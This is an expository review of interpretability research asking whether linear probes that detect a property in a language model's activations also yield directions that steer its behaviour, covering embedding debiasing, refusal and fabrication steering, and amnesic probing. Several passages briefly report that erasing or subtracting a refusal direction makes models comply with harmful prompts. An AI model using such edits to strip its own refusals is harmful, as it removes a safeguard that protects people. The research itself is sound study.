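Researchers studying gender bias faced a similar problem several years earlier with word embeddings, which assign each word a single fixed vector. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then removed that projection from words that should be neutral, which is the same operation as erasing a direction from an activation, and this left those words with no gender bias by their definition.

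Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender labels for 99.9 percent of the words before debiasing and 92.5 percent afterwards. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The method had set the words' projection onto the gender direction to zero while hardly changing the relations among them.

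This left open whether such measurements predict what a system does when it uses the embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the most common measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two word lists A and B, such as male and female terms, it starts from

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

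where a ranges over A and b over B. It then compares s between two further lists, such as career words and family words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings more and less biased, trained systems on each version, and measured bias in the systems' output. One task was coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the other was hate-speech detection. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in coreference for one type of embedding. No correlation held across tasks, languages and embedding types, and some were negative.

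Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, later traced part of this failure to mismatched word lists. The earlier WEAT lists covered topics such as mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations. When they took the lists from the coreference test, the rank correlation rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched lists. Even in coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

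*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that matching also matters in language models. An internal bias measure correlated strongly with bias in a task, but the correlation disappeared when the experimenters computed the measure on a different dataset (r² = 0.025). The reference texts in a steering study serve the same purpose as these word lists and datasets. If they differ from the steered answers in situation or style, a low similarity may reflect that mismatch, and a good match on one task doesn't guarantee a good match on another.

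A study that used prompts instead of embeddings also found a gap between association and action in recent models. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to estimate the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then had the same models score applications that were identical except for the name. Across models, the strength of the association correlated only weakly with its effect on decisions (r = 0.201). With eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so this correlation alone shows little about whether the two are related. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap in association, assigning elite surnames 62 percentage points more probability of high status than common ones. Yet the difference in its application scores fell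 within a tenth of a standard deviation, the study's preset limit for a negligible effect.

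## What a probe's accuracy says about control

A probe can read a property accurately from a model's activations at some layer even if that property doesn't affect what the model does. The probe's weights define a direction, but pushing the activations along it won't necessarily change the model's behavior.

A well-known result supports this reasoning. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single mean-difference direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that erasing it stops a model from refusing. For other behaviors, this approach has been less effective.

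### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The probe classifies new examples accurately.
2. It does so by reading the property itself, and not something that accompanies the property in the examples.
3. The model uses this information when it produces the behavior.
4. The probe's direction is close to the one the model uses.
5. Adding more of that direction changes the behavior as intended, without disrupting other computation enough to cancel the gain.

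A probe's accuracy directly tests only premise 1. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this limitation to the order of training. Experimenters train the model first, freeze it, and then train the probe on its activations. The probe's training doesn't use the model's outputs, so a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property.

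Premise 4 can fail even when the others hold, because the best direction for detection depends on noise. Take the toy model again, where the Yes-minus-No logit difference equals the first coordinate. Suppose a property raises the first two coordinates by 2 on average, but the first has a standard deviation of 4 within each group and the second only 1. If the noise is bell-shaped and independent, the best linear probe weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance, which gives 2/16 and 2/1. It almost ignores the coordinate that controls the answer. Adding three different directions at strength 3 to the activation (−2, 0, 0), where P(Yes) starts at 0.12, gives:

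| Direction, scaled to length one | Accuracy as a detector | P(Yes) after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe (0.06, 1.00, 0) | 85% | 0.14 |
| Mean difference (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 69% | 0.53 |
| First coordinate (1, 0, 0) | 60% | 0.73 |

I chose these numbers to make the two rankings exactly opposite. Real activations may not behave this way, but training a probe does not prevent opposite rankings.

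### Control tasks and selectivity

Premise 2 is easier to test. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 after observing that a probe's accuracy may say more about the probe than about the model. A control task keeps the activations but assigns the labels at random, for example by giving each word an arbitrary part of speech. A probe can do well on it only by memorizing. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

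selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while nonlinear probes often combine high accuracy with low selectivity.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how a control can reveal that a probe's high accuracy is misleading. A two-layer neural network was trained to predict an object's typical color from a model's activations, and a prediction counted as correct if the right color was among the top ten guesses. Across six models, the probe scored 82 to 88 percent, while a control trained with the colors shuffled among the objects scored 88 to 99 percent. Both scores are high because there are so few common colors that ten guesses usually include the right one, whatever the object. By contrast, when the task was to name a word's first letter, the probe on Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.912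 and its control 0.346, for a selectivity of 0.57.

High selectivity doesn't rule out every shortcut. If all the invented countries in a dataset have odd spellings, a probe that relies on spelling will do well on the real labels and badly on shuffled ones. Detecting the shortcut requires examples where it and the property give different answers. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, includes such examples in its detection test, using texts where a related word appears in a sense that should not count as the concept.

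Selectivity also doesn't indicate whether the model uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from those models' activations. But Belinkov also cites a study in which properties that were easier to extract had more influence on the model's predictions.

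### JSON fences and invented countries

Galeone and colleagues compared detection and control for two behaviors in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The first was formatting. When they asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in a markdown code fence, which begins with three backticks. They took the output vector for the opening brace of clean JSON, subtracted the one for the fence, and scaled the result to length one. Projecting activations onto this direction separated fenced from clean output. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 with strength 3.5 removed the fence from every answer, while the JSON stayed valid and its arithmetic correct. None of the 100 random directions or ten directions built from irrelevant token pairs affected the fence.

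Here one direction both predicts and changes the model's choice between the two tokens, but its construction nearly guarantees that. Close to the last layer, the projection onto it is roughly the difference between the two tokens' logits, so adding to the projection changes the same choice that it predicts. When Galeone and colleagues instead built a direction from the activations of fenced and clean answers, it was nearly at right angles to the first.

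The second behavior was making up answers about things that don't exist. The test used 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly on questions left out of its training, with an AUC of 1.000. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

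The probe may have partly detected how unfamiliar the names were. Before the model had computed anything, the length of the name's input vector separated invented from real entities with 83 percent accuracy. Galeone and colleagues argue that the signal is not purely superficial, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUC of 0.993. That result is consistent with a signal of how well the model has learned a name, but unfamiliar spelling could also contribute.

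They then built two directions for detection. One was the mean difference between activations on invented and real entities. The other was the average output vector for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "The". Both detected invented entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. When used for steering, the output-based direction cut fabrication from about 70 to about 40 percent, with no false refusals on 50 real questions, while the mean difference made the model refuse less and fabricate more. This is the clearest counterexample to the argument from decodability, because two detectors of almost equal accuracy had opposite effects on behavior.

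Two further tests suggest that the model makes little use of the signal the detectors measure. One sparse autoencoder feature fired on 88 percent of invented entities and no real ones, but amplifying it did not change refusals, even at 50 times its normal activity. Removing the detection component from the activation barely changed the next-token prediction for Norlandia.

### The 15-degree rotation

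For control, Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from output vectors, using words such as "No" and "cannot" against words such as "Yes" and "The". Its cosine with the output-based detection direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. They mixed the two directions with

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

where d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction, scaled to length one. At 15 degrees the mixture is still mostly detection, with weights of 0.97 and 0.26.

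This rotated direction was tested at strength 15 on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent on 30 questions with obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent on 30 harder ones, such as a question about who signed the fictitious Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only one of the 55 real questions.

These figures compare steering with no steering, so they don't isolate the effect of the rotation. The only test that varied the angle used 20 invented entities, and the model refused 12 of them without steering. It refused 17 with the unrotated detection direction, 18 at 15 degrees and 16 at 90 degrees, so rotating by 15 degrees added only one refusal. The detection direction alone might also have produced most of the gain on the harder items, but nobody tested it on them.

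### Why the cosine does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and control directions does not explain why invented entities are hard to steer and formatting is easy. When they compared a detector built from activations with the controlling direction, the cosine was close to the chance level for both behaviors. Earlier cosines of 0.12 for invented entities and 1 for formatting had suggested a difference, but the 1 came from comparing a vector with itself. Their two detectors for invented entities also show that there is no single detection direction to compare with the controlling direction.

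The cosine also failed to predict behavior in other models. It was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, yet Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented entity while Gemma 2 2B usually fabricated an answer. Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13, almost the same as the 2B model's, but resisted the steering that worked on the smaller model.

Galeone and colleagues still regard the small positive cosine as a stable signature of the gap between detecting and acting. The word lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" is promoted in one and opposed in the other. If all the output vectors had equal length and were at right angles to each other, these overlaps alone would give

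(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

Real output vectors are less regular than this estimate assumes, but it is close to the reported 0.12. Shared words would also explain why the value is similar across models and why instruction tuning barely changed it, from 0.1197 to 0.1200. The conclusion that detection and control are far from aligned still holds, because the mean-difference detector doesn't depend on a word list and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

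Galeone and colleagues suggest checking whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it, instead of relying on the cosine. The formatting direction detected fences with an AUC near 1, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUC of about 0.7. The hypothesis is sensible, but it is based on two behaviors, and testing it requires already having a direction that steers.

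### A weak signal in medical answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, asked whether a probe that recognizes a kind of reasoning error can help correct it. Liu tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and sampled ten answers to each training question. If at least six were correct, Liu labeled any incorrect answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99 percent of incorrect answers were that long, so in practice the label means an error on a question the model usually gets right.

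The probe had to tell overthinking errors from other errors, and it was not very good at it. Its accuracy was 71.6 percent, while always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7 percent. The abstract reports the 71.6 percent as balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the two classes. The body of the paper reports it as plain accuracy and gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent, with an AUROC of 0.672. The body must be right, because the probe recognized 34 percent of overthinking errors and 90 percent of the others, which average 62 percent.

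Liu tried 29 steering configurations, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. They included mean differences, probe weights, edits at several layers at once and combinations of up to five directions. None significantly improved accuracy, and the largest gain was 1.8 percentage points. Liu describes the effects as near zero, which fits most configurations, but seven of the 29 significantly reduced accuracy before correction for multiple tests. The worst, which pushed along the direction shared by all types of error, reduced it by 12.1 points.

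Steering can change many individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy. In one configuration with a net change of −0.2 points, 32.0 percent of the wrong answers became right with steering and 17.4 percent of the right ones became wrong. About 65 percent of answers were right before steering, so each kind of change affected about 11 percent of all questions. Some of these changes were probably sampling noise, because unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 percent between runs.

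Liu also reports a per-question correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering. Taken at face value, this means steering helped no more on questions where the probe was more confident. But Liu does not explain the calculation, and if most changes to individual answers are noise, we would expect a correlation near zero anyway.

The study is a weak test of the general argument because a probe with an AUROC of 0.672 barely satisfies premise 1. Failure to steer with that probe's direction is therefore little evidence about properties that a probe predicts accurately. Liu also tried a stronger probe, which distinguished correct answers from overthinking errors with 81.5 percent accuracy. Steering with it produced a gain of 1.5 points at one strength, which was not significant, and a loss of 3.8 points at twice that strength.

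The other reason is that there was little accuracy to gain. Overthinking made up 31 percent of errors in the training samples, and the model got roughly 35 percent of test questions wrong. If overthinking made up the same share of test errors, correcting every such error would add about 11 points, and correcting one in five would add about 2. The confidence interval for the configuration that changed accuracy by −0.2 points runs from −2.8 to +2.4, so it can't exclude a 2-point gain. The true share was probably below 31 percent, because Liu tested at temperature 0.1, where the model mostly answers such questions correctly. However, in a test on 300 questions at temperature 0.8, where these errors are more common, steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points (p = 0.031).

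The signal was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. A related probe was trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and among the 60 percent of answers it rated most reliable, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than overall. Liu also trained a small network to edit each activation differently, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). That gain is smaller than the spread between unsteered runs and needs replication, but some of the failure may have come from adding the same vector to every question.

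### Better detectors and better steering vectors

Work on truthfulness in 2023 suggested that directions with higher detection accuracy also steer better. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to humor, creativity, quality and appropriateness in four Llama 2 and Mistral models. Better detection clearly went with better steering only for truthfulness, and the relationship was weak or absent for the other concepts.

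The concept of appropriateness shows how premise 2 can fail. Von Rütte and colleagues defined it as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, and a probe detected it with about 90 percent accuracy in the late layers of Llama 2 Chat. Steering with the resulting vectors raised or lowered the models' compliance with all requests, toxic or not. The vectors apparently captured compliance rather than appropriateness.

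They also found the pattern from the toy example. Logistic regression detected appropriateness most accurately, but on average across concepts, mean differences steered better in three of the four models, on a score that weighs the change in behavior against lost fluency.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues ranked methods on both detecting and steering concepts, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Mean differences were among the best detectors, while prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Prompting and fine-tuning don't involve a detection direction, so these rankings are weaker evidence against the argument than they may appear. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, allows a more direct comparison because it trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make text containing it more likely. It was competitive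 on both tasks, which suggests that one direction can serve both purposes fairly well, at least if its training rewards both.

Comparing layers for a single behavior gives mixed results. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how well a refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Across eight layers, better separation went with a stronger steering effect (ρ = 0.945), although both increased with depth. At layer 0, the direction classified 65 percent of prompts correctly, and subtracting it left the example answers unchanged. At layer 13, it classified every prompt correctly, and subtracting it made the model comply.

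With factual completions, a trained probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the best layer for steering. For sequences such as days and months, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic the difference was small, 0.113 against 0.130. Billa reports that the probe exceeded 93 percent accuracy at every layer, and attributes this to the probe's capacity to separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. But Billa tested the probe on held-out prompts, where capacity alone doesn't help. Class sizes may be a better explanation, since only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to pick those out, labeling every prompt negative would have been 97.7 percent accurate.

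### Readability through the model's own output

Billa proposes replacing the trained probe with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalization and output vectors to an activation from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last layer. The measure is the share of prompts for which the top-ranked token is then the correct answer. It requires no training, so it can't pick up a shortcut from labelled examples.

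Billa tested the measure on 24 pairs of opposed answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, the steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and those with the other. Peak readability predicted how much steering could raise the target's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens gave the correct continent for 41 percent of prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.198. For ancient versus modern, both figures were zero.

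Near the last layer, steering likely works if v points toward the target token's output vector. The change in the logits is approximately αJv, and since little computation remains at that depth, J is close to the matrix W of output vectors and the change is roughly αWv. Parity is an exception that supports this explanation. The lens read "even" or "odd" correctly for 27 percent of prompts, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. The steering vector pointed in the wrong direction, ranking "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

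These correlations are much stronger than any found for detection accuracy, but they are inflated by the many pairs that had almost no readability and almost no steering effect. Among pairs with readability above 10 percent, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Dose is another problem, as it was for separation. Billa added the raw mean differences, so some of the least readable concepts also received far weaker interventions. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector had a length of 112.5 for continents, 13.9 for parity and 2.4 for natural versus artificial.

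Billa mostly measured the effect of steering by the probability of a single token, but one demonstration used generated text. In it, steering Gemma 2 2B toward Paris at layer 22 led the model to place Big Ben in the heart of Paris. The same edit at the middle layer, where readability was zero, had no effect.

### Steering toward answers that nobody can read

Nadaf expected the logit lens to fail wherever steering failed, and found cases where steering succeeded although the lens did not show the answer. The study used function vectors, which are mean activation differences between prompts that include worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. Adding one can make a model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering counted as successful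 if the model's accuracy was above 10 percent, and the lens counted as successful if the answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10 percent of the time.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, ten were only steerable, three were only readable, and one was neither. In the most striking of the ten, steering Llama 3.1 8B to name capitals reached an accuracy of 0.880, with an average of 0.665 across eight prompt wordings. In the unsteered model, the lens decoded the answer for at most 5.6 percent of prompts at any layer.

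Part of this gap probably comes from scoring. At the last layer, the lens reading is essentially the model's own ranking of next tokens, so if a steered model is about to name the right capital, the capital should show up there. But even after steering, the lens identified the capital for at most 7.8 percent of prompts. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the first token. The model may have written another word before the capital.

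Nadaf also tried the two-layer probe described earlier, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the remaining five involve the colors of objects, where the control network scored so high that no probe could have shown much selectivity. That leaves two candidates for steering without decodable information, first letters in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and synonyms in Mistral 7B Instruct.

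The choice of which property to look for matters more. A function vector seems to carry an instruction to perform a task, and Nadaf found that passing even successful ones through the output vectors gave incoherent lists of tokens. Failing to read "Paris" in the unsteered model doesn't show that the instruction to name a capital is unreadable. The function vector is the average difference between prompts with and without examples, so those two groups differ along it on average by construction.

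This also explains how Nadaf's and Billa's results can both hold. Billa's vectors push every prompt toward one fixed word, and they work late in the model, close to the output. Function vectors work best in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, and the many layers that follow turn the instruction into a different answer for each prompt. Low readability through the output is therefore a good reason to doubt a vector meant to promote a particular word at that layer, but not to give up on one meant to change the task the model performs.

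## Probe readings taken after the intervention

Experimenters can also run a probe after steering to check whether it assigns the edited activations to the target class. At the edited layer, a positive result follows arithmetically from the edit, regardless of how the rest of the model responds. A reading taken further from the edit can be more informative, but less so if the activations there still contain much of the edit.

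### Why the reading can be guaranteed

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b and assigns the target class when the score is above zero. Adding αv changes the score to

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

The score moves by α(w·v) whatever the prompt. Unless v is exactly at right angles to w, some positive or negative α will push the score past any threshold. If s is the score before the edit, the strength needed to reach a chosen probability p is

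α = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − s) / (w·v)

Even a random steering vector can flip a probe if the edit is large enough. Suppose the probe's weight vector w has length 2 and its logit before steering, s, is −3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05. Adding αv, where v is a unit vector along w, raises the probability to 0.99 at α = 3.8. A unit vector whose cosine with w is 0.1 needs α = 38 to reach the same probability. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine with w of about 1/64 in absolute value, so it needs an α of about 240.

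In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this equation to set the steering strength separately for each prompt and layer. They steered toward and away from four properties, including sarcasm, hate speech and positive sentiment, aiming for probe probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001. The success rate was 1.000 in all eight cases.

The generated text changed much less than the probe readings. In one example, steering toward hate speech produced a sentence praising diverse perspectives. For sentiment, Gao and colleagues also had a judge score the text without knowing which method produced it. Across 160 cases, the average strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 to 2.88 out of 10. A rival method for finding the direction, with its steering strength set by the same equation, reached only 2.14. Both methods target the same probability on their own probes, so success on the probe can't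 explain why one steered better.

### Taking the reading further from the edit

A second probe, trained on different examples, guards against a direction that fits the quirks of one training set. But at the edited layer, its score moves by α(w₂·v), where w₂ is its weight vector, and the experimenter can calculate that without running the model. The reading shows how well w₂ and v align but doesn't measure how the model responds.

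A later layer is a better place to look, although part of the shift there is still automatic. The residual stream carries αv forward, so the activation at a later layer changes by αv + r, where r is the change in what the layers in between add. A probe with weights w_L at that layer shifts by

α(w_L·v) + w_L·r

Only the second term depends on the model's response. The experimenter can calculate the first term and subtract it.

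In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked how the effect of a steering edit changed across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model read short stories and rated how happy or sad the story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from the activations. Adding the happiness probe's weights at a single layer raised the probe reading at that layer, but the increase faded within a few layers and the ratings didn't change. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the shift lasted to the output and the ratings changed. Steering with a mean-difference vector changed the ratings even when it was applied at a single layer.

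In this case, the later readings correctly indicated whether behavior had changed, but the reading at the edited layer did not. Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers cancel the edit. The readings alone can't establish this because each layer had its own probe. If the later probes' directions were nearly at right angles to v, the reading would fade even with αv fully intact. Projecting the change in the later activation onto v would distinguish the two explanations, because the projection stays near its original size unless something cancels it.

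The cleanest option is to remove the edit before taking the reading. The experimenter lets the steered model write an answer, then gives that text to the original model and probes its activations. The reading can then change only if the text changed. Used this way, the probe is a text classifier and can make the same kinds of mistakes, such as responding to the topic when the behavior is absent.

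### Speaker groups in speech recognition

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compares probe readings with an easily measured behavior, the word error rate of speech recognizers. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Recognizers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. If an encoder's activations reveal a speaker's group, moving the activations toward those of a group with fewer errors might reduce the gap.

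They tested this idea in three models, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The steering direction was either a difference between group averages or the weights of a probe, and they added it at one layer, at every moment of the recording. They then applied separately trained probes to the layers that followed. Four of their cases show how loosely the readings and the errors were related:

| Model and direction of edit | Clips | Target reading at the next layer | Error rate before | Change, in points | Share of the group gap closed |
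|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 779 | 5.52% → 99.87% | 12.81% | −0.237 | 31% |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 263 | 17.87% → 98.48% | 27.62% | −0.440 | 4% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English speakers | 36 | 2.78% → 47.22% | 11.96% | −0.684 | 8% |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 779 | 8.09% → 99.87% | 36.76% | +0.118 | −3% |

In both male-to-female cases, the edit moved all but one of the 779 clips into the target class. In Whisper, the shift lasted to the end of the encoder, where the target reading was 96.53 percent, compared with 5.13 percent without steering, but the error rate fell by only about a quarter of a point. In Wav2Vec2, the shift had almost vanished by the last layer, where the reading was 40.56 percent with steering and 39.67 percent without. Recognition became slightly worse, but the true effect could be zero, since about one in seven bootstrap resamples showed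 an improvement.

The Wav2Vec2 result fits the view that a late reading is more informative than an early one. The Whisper result shows that even a lasting shift can have little effect on behavior. The recognizer may use little information about the speaker's group when transcribing. The gap between groups may also come from differences in recording quality or sentence difficulty, which moving the activations would not fix.

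The probe readings probably exaggerated the shifts because the probes used the average activation over the whole recording, and adding the same vector at every moment moves that average by the full vector. The small gains in recognition are also uncertain. Bourrel and colleagues chose 22 settings for retesting after an exploratory search, and only nine had 95 percent intervals entirely below zero. They did not test random vectors of the same size, so even those gains may not depend on the speaker's group.

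### Wagers and the sign of the edit

Reversing the sign of an edit tests whether the direction controls a behavior. If it does, the behavior should also reverse, at least for edits of moderate size. A probe at the edited layer cannot provide this check, because −α moves its score exactly as far as +α in the opposite direction, whether or not the behavior changes.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, applied this test to the realization effect, the finding that human gamblers tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open and less after one that has been settled. They built a mean-difference direction from 756 pairs of prompts describing open and settled outcomes, using layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version projected further along the direction in 91 percent of new pairs. The figure was 81 percent for the prompts that asked the model to choose a wager.

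They then steered the model on 648 of these wager prompts. The table gives the average change from the unsteered answer, with positive scales pointing toward "settled":

| Scale | Wager, in Swiss francs | Risk rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case, but the average wager rose slightly in both directions of the edit. At a scale of 50, the part of the effect that reverses with the edit's sign is (7.24 − 11.80)/2, or about −2 francs, and the part that does not is (7.24 + 11.80)/2, or about +10 francs. Most of the increase therefore did not come from the difference between open and settled outcomes.

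The size of the edit suggests that weak steering does not explain the result. On the wager prompts, settled versions projected about 137 units further along the direction than open ones. If the steering scale uses the same units, +150 is larger than that difference and would make the probe classify a typical open prompt as settled. Walsh and Barkett argue instead that even a weak edit should have produced a reversal at −50. This is not convincing, because a weak effect could easily disappear in the noise, and they report no confidence intervals.

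The risk ratings are less clearly a null result. They fell almost steadily as the steering scale increased, from +0.094 to −0.080. The trend is tiny on a five-point scale, but a weak control direction would produce the same pattern. The experiment also covered only one layer, applied the edit only at the last token position, and lost about a quarter of the prompts to badly formatted answers.

Natural variation in the activations supports the main conclusion. Within matched pairs, differences in projection were almost uncorrelated with differences in wagers (r = 0.072) or risk ratings (r = 0.001). Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher per standard deviation of projection, but this difference fell to 5 francs after Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt features such as topic and amount.

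### Erasing a property and testing what remains

Erasing a direction guarantees the probe's reading, just as pushing the probe to its target does. Removing the component of the activation h along the probe's weight vector w leaves w·h' = 0, so the probe gives every input the same score and can do no better than guessing. Any change in the model's behavior has to be measured separately.

Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the property along another, as happened with gender in the debiased word embeddings. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, erases the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the final activations of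 BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94 percent.

Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered BERT's word accuracy to 62 percent, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90 percent. A probe could read whether a word begins a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, yet erasing that information still left word accuracy at 94 percent. BERT apparently did not use the information at that point, although it may have used it in earlier layers. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much erasure hurt performance.

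The random comparison is essential because INLP can remove hundreds of directions from an activation with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more selective methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes all the information a linear classifier could use, and it distorts the activations less than INLP does. Their results for two properties were:

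| Property and method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, INLP | 779 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role, mean projection | 41 | 14.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role, LEACE | 41 | 14.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech, INLP | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
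| Detailed part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Detailed part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

All three methods brought probe accuracy close to chance, which is 11.4 percent for grammatical role and 13.2 percent for part of speech. But word accuracy after erasing grammatical role ranged from 9 to 87 percent. The probe reading after the edit is therefore a poor measure of how much the edit changed the model's behavior.

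Random removal with INLP did even more damage than targeted removal, so the collapse was no evidence that BERT relied on either property. With the newer methods, targeted removal clearly harmed performance, while random removal had almost no effect. The revised experiment provides stronger evidence that BERT uses grammatical role, but the estimated effect is much smaller, at 7 to 15 points instead of more than 80. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy returned to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent after INLP had erased grammatical role, which suggests that INLP had destroyed other information too. They report single runs on three properties, though the differences are too large for this to matter much.

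### When classifiers and judges agreed

Probe readings sometimes match behavior. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) steered two small models, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Phi 3.5 mini, toward humor, rudeness, excitement and sadness. They compared their method, which moves activations along curved paths, with ordinary straight-line steering. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and a linear classifier estimated from the activations whether the trait was present. Raval and colleagues report that the two measures performed similarly, but they show this only in plots and give no correlation.

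Several features of the experiment favored agreement. The classifier read the last layer, while the edit was at layer 10 in Llama and layer 22 in Phi, so later layers could have canceled the edit or left it unused. The classifier also read the last token of the finished answer, where it can detect the trait from the words the model has written. But the edit was still active during the reading, so it may have directly caused some of the shift.

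The classifier also measured nearly the same thing as the judge. Its training examples contrasted flat, neutral answers with answers that strongly expressed the trait, such as an excited reply with capital letters and exclamation marks. In the speech and wager studies, the probe measured a speaker's group or the status of a past bet, which differed from the behavior being studied. Many of the changes were also very large. Straight-line steering raised Phi's trait scores by 61 to 90 points out of 100, which almost any reasonable measure would detect.

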